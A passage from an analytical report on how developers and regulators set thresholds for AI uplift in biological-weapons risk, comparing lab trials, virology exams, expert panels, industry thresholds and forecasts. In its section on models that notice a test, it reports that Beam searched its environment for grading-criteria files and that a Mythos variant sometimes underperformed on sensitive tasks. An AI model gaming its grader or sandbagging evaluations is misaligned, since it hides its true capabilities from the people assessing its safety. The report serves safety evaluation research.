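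Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues publicly registered their main outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from. After the sessions ended, the researchers lowered the standard for one task because of a practical constraint. They did so before learning who had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour either group.

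Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent, and outside forecasters had also expected higher rates. With only nine successes, the trial had little power to detect a difference. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If Anthropic's cut-off of 2 had applied here, the trial could not have shown whether the models were above or below it, even with 153 people and eight weeks of laboratory work.

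The partial results slightly favoured AI. On one core task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55 percent of the others, just short of statistical significance. The gap was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions, but this evidence is weaker because the people who stayed may differ from those who left. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The best reading is probably that AI helped modestly, though it may have had no benefit or doubled success.

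Tests done entirely on computers have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight sets of tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did the coding tasks. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

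The participants, models and tasks all differed, so 4.16 and 1.42 don't measure the same thing. But the size of the gap suggests that the choice of task can matter more than whether the cut-off is 1.5 or 2. Laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. If a developer relied on written answers, its model would probably reach the cut-off well before it made a comparable difference in the laboratory, which some would consider a useful safety margin and others a false alarm.

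### When models outgrow a test

Trials are slow, so developers also give models written exams and compare the scores with those of human experts. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. It covers practical problems in virology, and a typical question lists between four and ten statements. To get credit, the model must select every correct statement and no others. Guessing at random on each statement would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in 1,000 with ten. Human experts average about 22 percent.

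That average was once a convenient cut-off. A model that knew less than the experts seemed unlikely to replace one, so a low score was reassuring. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on questions from their own specialities. By November 2026, the company Reflection's model Beam had reached 52 percent on the questions that need no images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Experts averaged 21.1 percent on those questions. On a related SecureBio test, all 13 models that Reflection compared beat the human reference score of 31 percent.

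Once every new model passes, the cut-off no longer separates models that need more scrutiny from those that don't. Passing also doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, because the exam measures knowledge, and ready access to knowledge helped beginners only modestly in the laboratory trial. A developer could raise the cut-off to 80 percent, but that number would have no meaning without a human score at that level for comparison.

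Small technical choices also matter more when the leading models have similar scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives scores from an old and an updated version of the virology test. Claude Opus 5 scored 59 percent on the old version and 55 percent on the updated one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 56 and 59 percent. A cut-off of 57 percent would have flagged only Opus 5 on the old version and only Mythos 5 on the updated one. Anthropic reasonably does not regard the differences as meaningful, which is a good reason not to base a threshold decision on them.

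METR argues that developers now need trials because exams can no longer rule out risk. But trials are slow. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and AI companies launched four new leading models while it was under way. It cost $1.9 million, which METR considers comparable to the cost of a major benchmark. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check what results from the quicker exams mean, so that developers could still use exams for each new release. This plan works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a trial finds more risk than expected. A company cannot do that with a model people have already downloaded, so the plan would not work for most of the leading biological AI tools.

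### The newest trials

Companies have continued to run small trials before release. Reflection gave ten people without scientific backgrounds access to Beam and another ten access to Kimi K3, an existing model that anyone can download. Each participant had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous biological project, and a specialist marked the plans against 14 criteria. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4. But eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, while one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

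The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that the sample was small and the difference was not significant, but concludes that neither model gives beginners material uplift. The trial cannsupport that conclusion because it had no group without AI. Comparing a new model with an existing one can help show whether a release would make matters worse, which was Reflection's main concern, but it would not reveal whether both models helped a great deal. The many zeros do suggest that neither helped much, at least in five hours.

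In June 2026 Anthropic reported a biology trial of Claude Mythos 5 with five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user. The teams estimated that the model gave them moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic reported no comparison group for this trial. A parallel trial in chemistry had seven people with the model and three without.

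Anthropic also ran an exercise on a defensive problem in agriculture, in which every team had the model and some teams included specialists in the subject. In June, two of the three teams without specialists beat all three teams that had them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September, the teams with specialists did slightly better. The model had changed, but with five or six teams, the difference could easily be due to who took part.

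Anthropic relied mostly on expert ratings to assess Mythos 5.1. Biologists gave the model a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the newer model the same or lower. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, since the trials are unlikely to change its assessment. This is a reasonable way to save money, but it makes the decision depend on an earlier judgement that the model does not advance the frontier.

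### Participants, hidden methods and models that notice a test

Volunteers in a trial are unlikely to resemble attackers. Someone planning real harm might be more determined and have months to learn how to use a model. That person would also have to find a laboratory and materials, both of which Active Site supplied. METR thinks it is still unclear whether trials overstate or understate the real effect. They may understate it because 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. But on the task Hong and colleagues analysed, people who used AI more did no better, which makes it less likely, though far from impossible, that more practice would have revealed a large benefit.

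Laboratory work with safer stand-ins, as in the Active Site trial, partly addresses the reliance on written plans. But Gupta and colleagues point out that researchers must never let anyone carry out an attack plan, so there will always be some gap between the outcome a trial measures and a real attack.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. During one of Reflection's computer-based tests, Beam searched its working environment for files that might contain the grading criteria, but found nothing useful. Anthropic reports that a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safety training still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks, though the company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. If a model performed below its ability during an uplift trial, the measured uplift would be too low, and the specialists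 marking the participants' work would be unable to tell.

Developers can look for signs of this. Reflection counted how often Beam mentioned being tested and found similar rates on most of its safety tests and on ordinary user requests. Reflection acknowledges in its report that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Long trials with human participants may be less exposed to the problem, because weeks of clumsy questions from beginners look more like everyday use than exam questions do.

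Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Developers reply that full disclosure would be dangerous, and this is true of some details. For example, the specialists who wrote Reflection's marking scheme left out several key items so that it could not serve as a guide. But that danger does not justify withholding the number of participants, the spread of their scores or the rule for deciding what counts as uplift. Hong and colleagues published all of these after an advisory board had considered the risks.

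### The missing trials of biological AI tools

None of these trials compared people with and without a biological AI tool. The closest evidence is from Anthropic, which can compare its models with 57 skilled human participants on a computer-based challenge in modelling and designing biological sequences. This comparison shows how a general-purpose model performs against people, but it does not show how much better those people would do with a specialised tool.

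A trial of such a tool would need a different design, with experts as participants because they gain most from design tools. The control group would need the best older software. If it had only a search engine, the measured benefit of the new tool would include everything that existing tools can already do. METR expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder, since experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. Few of the university groups that build these tools could pay for a trial on the scale of Active Site's, so for now their thresholds have to be based largely on what specialists think the tools can do.

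## Expert panels and agreed lists of concerning capabilities

Specialists can give an opinion on a biological AI tool that nobody has tested, so companies and governments often consult them. Panels tend to agree on which abilities would be worrying but have seldom tried to agree on how much of an ability is too much.

### How a Delphi study works

In a Delphi study, the organisers survey a panel anonymously in several rounds. Between rounds, they show members the group's answers, often with the reasons, so that members can reconsider their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to sway the rest.

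The organisers also need a numerical rule for consensus, and their choice of rule can determine whether the panel counts as agreeing. Suppose they ask 12 specialists to set the cut-off for a test in which graduates use a new tool to solve harmless design problems. Each specialist names the share of problems solved that should send the tool to outside review. The first answers, in percent, are 30, 40, 50, 50, 55, 60, 60, 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90. The organisers require at least 75 percent of the answers to be from 50 to 70, and only seven of the 12 are. After reading the others' reasons, one member moves from 40 to 50 and another from 75 to 70. Nine of the 12 answers are now in the range, so the organisers report a consensus and use the median answer, 60, as the cut-off. If they had required answers from 55 to 65, only four would have qualified and there would have been no consensus.

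Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026), in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, asked biosecurity specialists how synthetic biology, the engineering of living things from designed parts, might create new threats as it merges with AI and other technologies. They approached 25 specialists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 13 took part. The researchers interviewed each one in February 2024 without showing them the questions beforehand, then used the interviews to create a 131-item survey. Twelve panel members took the survey, which had two rounds, and the second round left out questions on which the panel already agreed. Ten members joined online workshops in April and August to discuss threat scenarios and policy.

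For consensus on a yes-or-no question, Sabra and colleagues required 80 percent of the panel to give the same answer. For a question with a scale, such as "very low" to "very high", 75 percent had to choose the same point. Because they expected a lot of disagreement, they added two weaker grades, called tendential consensus. The stronger of the two required 75 percent of answers to fall on two neighbouring points of the scale, and the weaker allowed three.

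Most of the scales had five points, so three neighbouring points cover more than half the scale. If 12 people answered at random, they would reach at least the weak grade slightly more than half the time and the strong grade about 6 percent of the time. Specialists do not answer at random, but a "weak tendential consensus" is very little evidence that they agree.

The panel reached full consensus that specialists know too little about biological weapons and that existing rules will not keep pace with the science, but also that biosafety law was sufficient as of 2024. Eight of the 12 members thought that engineered agents could become more relevant than conventional ones within ten years, yet the panel ranked natural outbreaks as its greatest concern and the deliberate release of a modified pathogen as its least. These answers could help a government set priorities, but the researchers did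 not ask what level of ability should trigger action. Most members' opinions changed little during the study, so the consensus mainly reflected what they already thought.

RAND used the Delphi method on a question closer to biological AI tools in *Understanding the Theoretical Limits of AI-Enabled Pathogen Design* (2025), in which specialists considered how far AI-enabled pathogen design could go in principle. A theoretical limit can help a regulator dismiss fears about things no tool could do. It is less useful for setting a threshold, because a tool could become dangerous long before it came near the limit.

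Researchers can also use expert elicitation, which collects experts' judgements without seeking consensus. For another RAND report, *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion*, Del Castello and Willis (2025) asked experts how mature eight life-science technologies were and how mature they would soon become. They used the answers to assess how far the technologies might lower barriers for non-state groups. Analysts could repeat this exercise every year and look for changes. The trend can be informative even if every rating is somewhat too high or too low, provided that the errors stay about the same. But if the organisers replace half the experts, the ratings may change even when the technology has not. Del Castello and Willis recommend consulting a broader variety of experts, which would make the ratings more representative but harder to compare with the first set.

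### Workshops and committees

At workshops, specialists discuss the questions face to face, and the organisers usually summarise the discussion without counting votes. RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, held a workshop in Paris on 11 February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. According to RAND, about 25 experts from government, industry and research attended. They filled in questionnaires beforehand and then held three sessions, including one on risk thresholds and ways to reduce risk.

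*Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted to move from broad scenarios to specific, measurable indicators. They favoured "if-then" thresholds, in which a government or company decides in advance what it will do if a tool gains a certain ability. They thought this could work even where nobody can quantify the full risk. Koessler and colleagues instead propose that companies start from a stated level of acceptable risk. The participants' approach is more practical for biology, where risk estimates are so poor, but without a stated level of acceptable risk it lacks the main check on whether a threshold is in the right place.

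The participants endorsed the form of the rule and left the details for later. In December 2026, Berke, Haydon and colleagues at RAND proposed a framework of this type in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. It links specific hazardous capabilities of biological tools, and their risk thresholds, to policy responses. They write that no existing mechanism ties guardrails to specific advances in the technology. Panjabi had called for clear triggers two months earlier in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026). Agreeing on the response in advance makes it harder for officials to delay once a trigger has occurred. But the rule works only if people can tell that the trigger has occurred, so somebody still has to define it precisely.

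A committee works more slowly than an anonymous study, and its members are publicly responsible for what they sign. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, appoint named specialists who hear evidence and write a single report. The biographies for another Academies committee, which wrote *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents*, disclose that its chair still owns stock in a biotechnology company where she used to be a senior vice president. Readers can take such an interest into account. In an anonymous study, they can at best see who was on the panel, as Sabra and colleagues' list of institutions allows, but not who gave which answer. Anonymity protects members from pressure, but it also means they don't have to defend a poor judgement.

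### The National Academies' list and how it has aged

For their 2025 report on AI in the life sciences, the National Academies asked a committee to consider threats that could spread between people and cause an epidemic or pandemic. The committee concluded that the tools available then could help design simple molecules but could not design a virus from scratch. It also named future capabilities that governments should monitor, including highly accurate prediction of pathogens' harmful traits and the design of complete infectious agents. The committee did not present its work as a formal risk assessment, which would also have to consider whether anyone intended to cause harm.

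These abilities differ in how easily a regulator could use them as triggers. Accuracy is a matter of degree, so a regulator would have to choose a test and decide what score counts as high. Whether a tool has designed a complete infectious agent is closer to a yes-or-no question, so a threshold based on it might not need a number.

A capability on an agreed list still needs a careful definition. Two weeks after telling Axios that most dangerous thresholds had not been crossed, the RAND researcher Steph Guerra wrote in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) that scientists had recently shown that AI can be used to produce novel viruses. The two statements are compatible, since a new virus need not be dangerous to people. Whether the new viruses count as the "fully replicating infectious agents" on the committee's list depends on whether the committee meant any virus or only one that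 could harm people, and on how much of the design the AI had to do. The committee had recommended monitoring, so no particular response depended on the answer. If a release decision had depended on it, developers and regulators could have argued about the wording for months.

The committee's conclusion about what tools could do was out of date, at least in its broadest form, within about 18 months, though its narrower judgement about biological agents with pandemic potential may still hold. A published response, *From capability uplift to capability governance* (2026), describes another way such assessments can become outdated, as separate design tools give way to systems that connect models, AI agents and automated laboratories. It argues that no single part of these systems determines the risk, so an accurate list of what individual tools can do may still miss the danger.

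### Capabilities instead of lists of pathogens

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (*PLOS Computational Biology*, 2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a list of concerning capabilities for people who design tests of biological models. They started with the categories of risky laboratory research that scientists and officials had developed over many years, and for each gave examples of how an AI model might make such research easier. Only one of the examples had been fully achieved and confirmed in the laboratory at the time, so the list mostly covers abilities that models might gain later.

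The paper has eight authors, five of them at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and they did not poll a panel. There is some reason to treat their list as a consensus, because earlier committees had already debated the categories. However, the examples of AI abilities are new, so those committees never considered them.

Pannu and colleagues argue against testing whether a model can help with named pathogens. Biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, so a dangerous trait could appear in something that is on no list. A list can also make people less alert to risks it omits. Pannu and colleagues accept that pathogen lists make rules clear and easy to follow, and they would keep them for purposes such as export control. Their own approach gives up much of that clarity, because competent biologists may disagree about whether a model makes a category of research substantially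 easier.

Pannu and colleagues also want evaluators to start with abilities that could lead to pandemics, because a toxin or a disease that does not spread harms a limited number of people. This narrows the work to a manageable size. It is a judgement about which harms matter most, and they acknowledge that it departs from traditional biosafety, which pays more attention to common, smaller accidents. The best reason to have a panel make this choice is probably that no experiment could settle it.

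### The industry's shared threshold

The most widely adopted agreement comes from AI companies. In its 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum compared the safety policies of six members and found slight variations on one threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with other available resources. As of May 2025, the companies' own wordings left much open, and several also covered chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

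| Company | Who receives the help | How much help counts | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | a non-expert | "material uplift" | other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | people with basic science or engineering backgrounds | "significantly assist" | online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | a poorly resourced attacker | "significantly assist" | not stated |
| Meta | small groups with low or moderate skill | enough to succeed at complex work | publicly available resources |
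| Microsoft ("high" level) | a moderately skilled person, or an expert working on a new threat | "meaningful uplift" | not stated |
| OpenAI ("high" level) | novices with a basic relevant technical background | "meaningful" assistance | tools available in 2021 |

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold, even if everyone agrees on how large an increase should count. Suppose that novices solve 10 percent of a set of problems with the tools of 2021, 25 percent with everything available today and 30 percent with a new model. The new model triples their success compared with 2021 but raises it by only a fifth compared with today. If the cut-off were a doubling, the model would cross a threshold worded like OpenAI's and stay well below one worded like Amazon's. The Frontier Model Forum sees merit in using a fixed year as the baseline, because otherwise each new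 model could stay below the threshold by being only slightly better than the last, while the total danger grew. It also warns that a fixed year may become too rigid as the world changes.

The Forum admits that "significant" has no agreed meaning and that developers must use their own judgement. It recommends combining several kinds of evidence but says it is still unclear which combination would show that a model had crossed the threshold. The companies have therefore agreed on which capabilities are concerning but not on a cut-off. An imprecise threshold is easier to defend here than it would be for a product ban, because crossing it mainly leads to further assessment or stronger safeguards.

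The agreement has a more basic limitation for biological AI tools, because the Forum reports full consensus only on measuring help to people with little skill. Several companies have a separate threshold for help to experts, but those thresholds vary more. Specialised design tools mostly benefit experts, so the part of the industry's position with the firmest support applies least to these tools.

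### What panels can do that tests cannot

Panels can consider the many tools that nobody has evaluated, including tools that do not exist yet. They can also be quick. The Paris workshop took one day, while the Active Site trial took more than a year. Publishing the results often takes much longer. Sabra and colleagues held their last workshop in August 2024 and published in April 2026, by which time the leading AI models had changed several times. A regulator could avoid most of that delay by convening its own panel and acting on the answers immediately.

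Expert panels can discuss relevant knowledge that would be unsuitable for a published benchmark. The panel in Sabra and colleagues' study included people from German and Austrian military institutions and from a Swiss government laboratory for protection against biological weapons. The panel and the researchers worked through an additional threat scenario, but the researchers withheld the results because the information could be hazardous. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the panel reasoned well. A second panel with the same access could repeat the exercise independently, and agreement between the two would be stronger evidence than either result alone.

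Developers may be more willing to accept a threshold that specialists from several sectors agreed on than one that an official chose alone. This matters for biological tools because no single government can supervise all their developers. The benefit depends on whether developers regard the panel as representative, since a university group, for example, has little reason to feel bound by a threshold that six large chatbot companies agreed on.

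### Who sits on the panel, and what they already believe

Sabra and colleagues recruited their panel from three German-speaking countries, partly through members' recommendations, which tend to bring in people who think alike. They deliberately left out experts on AI and the other technologies. Yet the panel ranked AI tools for protein design among the most relevant technologies, and Sabra and colleagues write that, in hindsight, an AI expert might have been an asset. The study was mainly about biosecurity, and 13 people is within the usual range for a Delphi panel, but judging what a design tool can do requires people who have used one.

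Recruiting more people helps with only some of these problems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of AI risks in general with 272 experts. In a panel that large, one member with eccentric views hardly affects the result. But if most members have read the same few papers, a large panel can be just as wrong as a small one, and the narrow spread of answers will make it look more certain.

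Expert groups in biosecurity seem to rely on some of the same arguments. Sandbrink's 2023 distinction between models that lower barriers and tools that raise the ceiling reappears almost unchanged in NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) and in the background to Sabra and colleagues' study. Participants at a 2025 roundtable organised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also used it, and the Frontier Model Forum cites Sandbrink's paper to support its threshold. The distinction is useful and may well be right, but the four groups' agreement is not four separate pieces of evidence for it.

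The organisations overlap as well. NTI co-hosted the Paris workshop, and a consultant representing NTI and a related organisation sat on Sabra and colleagues' panel. RAND co-hosted the workshop that favoured if-then thresholds, and RAND later published a set of them. This overlap is normal in a small field. One expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* warned that hurried work with little scrutiny could tie the field to certain paradigms too early or lead it to overlook some risks. Organisers could guard against this by inviting a few sceptics and publishing dissenting members' reasons, which a single consensus percentage doesn't show.

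Groups also tend to agree on wording that commits them to little. In NTI's statement, AI is "likely to lower barriers" and "could raise the ceiling". Participants at the Federation's roundtable "broadly agreed" that AI and biology are changing the risk landscape, but several stressed chatbots while others stressed specialised tools. Courts can apply vague words like "reasonable" because judges have decided thousands of cases and published their reasons. Companies could similarly clarify "significant uplift" by publishing the evidence behind each decision about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

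The most obvious worry about the industry's threshold is that companies wrote it for their own products. However, the Forum consulted academics and government officials, and it openly describes the ambiguity in its members' policies. The companies' concerns are also close to those independent specialists had already suggested. The conflict of interest matters more when each company decides whether its own model's uplift is "significant". A government could keep the industry's wording and give that decision to an outside panel.

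Finding such a panel for biological AI tools would be harder, because many of the people who understand the tools best also build them. Pannu and colleagues note that more than 100 people, many of them academic developers of these models, have promised to evaluate their systems for safety and security before release. Two of the paper's authors disclose that they signed the promise. A panel that excluded everyone with a stake would have little practical knowledge of the tools, so it is probably better to include some developers, disclose their interests and make sure they are not the majority.

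## Expert forecasts and how far experts agree

Some surveys ask specialists to estimate the probability of a disaster and how much it would rise if AI gained a particular ability. These estimates can be more useful for setting a threshold than a list of worrying abilities, because they attach a probability to each ability. A few of the estimates can also be checked.

### A survey on the risk of an epidemic

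The largest survey of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. According to TIME, it ran from December 2024 to February 2025. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78 percent had a doctorate and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

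Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3 percent. The Institute then described 13 things that language models might be able to do by early 2026 and asked participants for a new estimate assuming each one. The median expert estimate rose to 1.5 percent if models matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, an exam on practical virology. Several other abilities raised the estimate by about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

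The Institute also asked experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to carry out a hazardous laboratory procedure. Their median estimate was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies kept their leading models private and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. An AI company can take only the first two of these measures, since screening depends on legislators and DNA companies.

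The Institute's charts show a 95 percent confidence interval around each median, which indicates how precisely the survey estimated the median but not how widely the answers varied. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 77 people that gives a better idea of the spread. That survey's question about 2028 was almost the same, except that it also counted outbreaks causing a trillion dollars in damage. The median was again 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005 percent or less and a quarter gave 1 percent or more, figures that differ by a factor of 200.

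### From a conditional forecast to a threshold

Conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens, can link a limit on risk to a model's abilities, as Koessler and colleagues wanted. Suppose a government sets a limit of 1 percent on the yearly probability of an epidemic of this size. The experts' baseline of 0.3 percent is below that limit, but their estimate is 1.5 percent if models match the best virologists, so matching them would be a reasonable capability threshold. With a limit of 2 percent, the same forecasts would give no reason to act at that point.

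However, such forecasts don't isolate the effect of one model. If language models matched the best virologists by early 2026, AI would probably be advancing quickly in other ways too, and the experts may have allowed for that. If they did, some of the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent could come from abilities that the exam doesn't measure. Withholding one model would not bring the risk back to 0.3 percent, especially if competitors had released similar ones. A regulator would learn more by asking experts to compare two scenarios that differ only in whether a certain model is released, or in which safeguards it has. The Institute's questions about safeguards are closer to this kind of comparison.

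### Checking the forecasts against results

Most participants expected that models would not match the best team of virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey ended, the Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team. Models had probably also gained another of the listed abilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

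A government that had used these dates to decide when to prepare safeguards would have been at least five years late. Testers can check whether a model has passed an exam, so there is little reason to rely on a panel for that. The error is much weaker evidence about the risk estimates, because the participants were all wrong about the same event, which makes it one failed prediction rather than dozens of independent ones. Predicting how fast AI will improve also takes different knowledge from judging what an attacker could do. The true risk could be higher or lower than the experts thought.

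A single outcome is especially weak evidence of a forecast's accuracy when the forecast was close to 50 percent. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. Whether or not an attack followed, the result could not have shown that 50 percent was a bad estimate.

The early exam result lets us check whether the forecasts were consistent. If they were, the estimate for 2028 should have risen to about 1.5 percent once models matched the best virologists. Parry and colleagues ran their first survey no earlier than August 2025, after the o3 result, and the median was still 0.3 percent. The participants may have been different people, some may not have known about the result, and others may have thought that companies' new safeguards reduced the risk. Experts may also overestimate how much a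 test result will alarm them before it arrives. The Institute told TIME that it planned to survey the original experts again, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The main purpose of the later survey was to forecast the Active Site laboratory trial before its results were known. The figures below are the median forecasts for the share of beginners who would complete all three core tasks.

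| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This panel overestimated how much AI models would help in a laboratory, whereas the earlier panel had underestimated how well they would do in an exam. Both errors matter for the 1.5 percent estimate, which depends on how far success in a virology exam translates into practical help.

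The virologists did worst, although they knew the most about the work. There were only 17 of them, so the difference could be due to chance, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result. Still, the result is a reason to include some practised forecasters on a panel that has to produce probabilities.

Learning the results changed the risk estimates only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that, in a future trial, 25 percent of beginners succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. The median estimate then rose to 0.7 percent. In the forecasters' view, a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk. A developer could use an estimate like this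 to choose a cut-off for a trial, which would be a closer proxy for risk than an exam score.

### Reviewers who judged the same projects

Reviewing research seems easier than forecasting, because the project is real and comes with a written description. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025), Greene, Alexanian and Palmer tested how far such reviewers agree. In 2021 they recruited 18 experts in reviewing dual-use research (useful research that someone could also misuse) and 49 students who had recently taken part in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition.

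Each expert assessed up to four real projects from past competitions, reading four to eight pages about each. Working alone, the experts answered questions adapted from a US government guide and rated each project's overall risk from 1 to 5. They also considered eight possible measures, ranging from more training to stopping the project. Eight to 11 experts assessed each project.

For two of the projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Pairs of experts who assessed the same project agreed on about 60 percent of the measures, not much more than the 50 percent expected if they had tossed coins. Agreement was only 53 percent on milder measures, such as extra monitoring. It was 81 percent on modifying or stopping a project, largely because experts seldom recommended either. If each expert had an independent one-in-ten chance of recommending a measure,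 two experts would agree 82 percent of the time.

Greene and colleagues expected experts to agree with each other more than students did, but found no evidence of this. The experts gave lower risk ratings than students on average (2.3 against 2.9) and recommended fewer measures per project (2.4 against 3.6), possibly because they had seen more projects fail or knew more about what precautions cost. The experts' estimates of the share of current synthetic biology research that could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3 to 100 percent.

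The study probably overstates the disagreement in real reviews. Reviewers normally discuss a project with colleagues and can ask the researchers for more information. Greene and colleagues also chose projects that were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous. But a cut-off matters most in these borderline cases, since almost any cut-off would sort the obvious ones correctly.

### What this means for a consensus cut-off

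American policy requires review groups to have at least five people. In the study, two of the eight experts who gave an opinion on stopping one project wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all experts share that view, a randomly chosen group of five has a 24 percent chance of including nobody who holds it and about a 10 percent chance of including a majority who do. If the groups decided by majority vote, roughly one institution in ten would stop a project that the others allowed. Eight people are too few to measure the true share, but any sizeable minority view would lead to similar inconsistency between institutions.

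A small panel that sets a cut-off for a biological AI tool may also reach a clear consensus on 60 percent when another, equally qualified panel would have chosen 40 percent. A regulator could check for this by convening two or three panels separately, and could publish all their answers before choosing a number.

Some disagreement is easy to remove. Experts gave one project involving a psychoactive drug an average rating of 1.8, while students gave it 3.5. Greene and colleagues suspect the two groups had different ideas about whether illegal drugs counted as a dual-use risk, which one sentence in the instructions could have settled. They also suggest giving reviewers the same background facts and having each write down an opinion before the discussion starts.

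Clearer instructions will not help if reviewers agree about the danger but disagree about how much danger is acceptable. In such cases, Greene and colleagues suggest that the government set one cautious limit for everyone, as the US nuclear regulator does. They add that agreement matters less when a precaution is cheap.

### A larger panel, but not of biologists

In Saeri and colleagues' study, 272 AI experts gave an average probability of 21 percent that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within about five years. The average fell to 12 percent if governments and companies made "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk. Spread evenly over five years, 21 percent is about 4.6 percent a year, roughly 15 times the Forecasting Research Institute's baseline.

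However, the two surveys asked about very different things. Saeri and colleagues combined cyberattacks with every kind of weapon and counted any financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so a single cyberattack could qualify even if nobody died. They also deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so experts may have had different policies in mind when they lowered their estimates.

Participants rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 84 of the 272 claimed expertise in this one. Saeri and colleagues recruited people who work on AI risk and do not say how many were biologists. Some of the 84 may know a lot about biological weapons, but others are probably cybersecurity specialists. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated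 frequencies. Neither 21 nor 12 percent is an estimate of biological risk, and a regulator should not use either to set a threshold for biological AI tools.

### What a median can hide

A median is popular because one extreme answer barely affects it. But it can misrepresent what the panel thinks, as in this invented example with five forecasters.

| Forecaster | Yearly risk now | Yearly risk if models pass a test |
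|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| B | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| D | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| E | 5% | 5% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Mean | 1.4% | 1.6% |

Four of the five forecasters think the test makes no difference, yet the medians, which are the same as in the Institute's survey, suggest that passing it makes an epidemic five times as likely. The example is deliberately extreme, and the real experts probably agreed more about the direction of the change. Organisers can avoid the problem by also publishing how much each person's own estimate changed.

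The example also shows that the choice of average can decide whether a risk is acceptable. If the government's limit is 1 percent, today's risk is below the limit using the median forecast but above it using the mean. A regulator who considers every forecaster equally likely to be right should use the mean to calculate expected deaths, because even a small chance that E is right adds a great deal to the total. But using the mean allows E alone to push the panel's estimate over the limit. Neither method is perfect, so the organisers should choose one before they see the forecasts.

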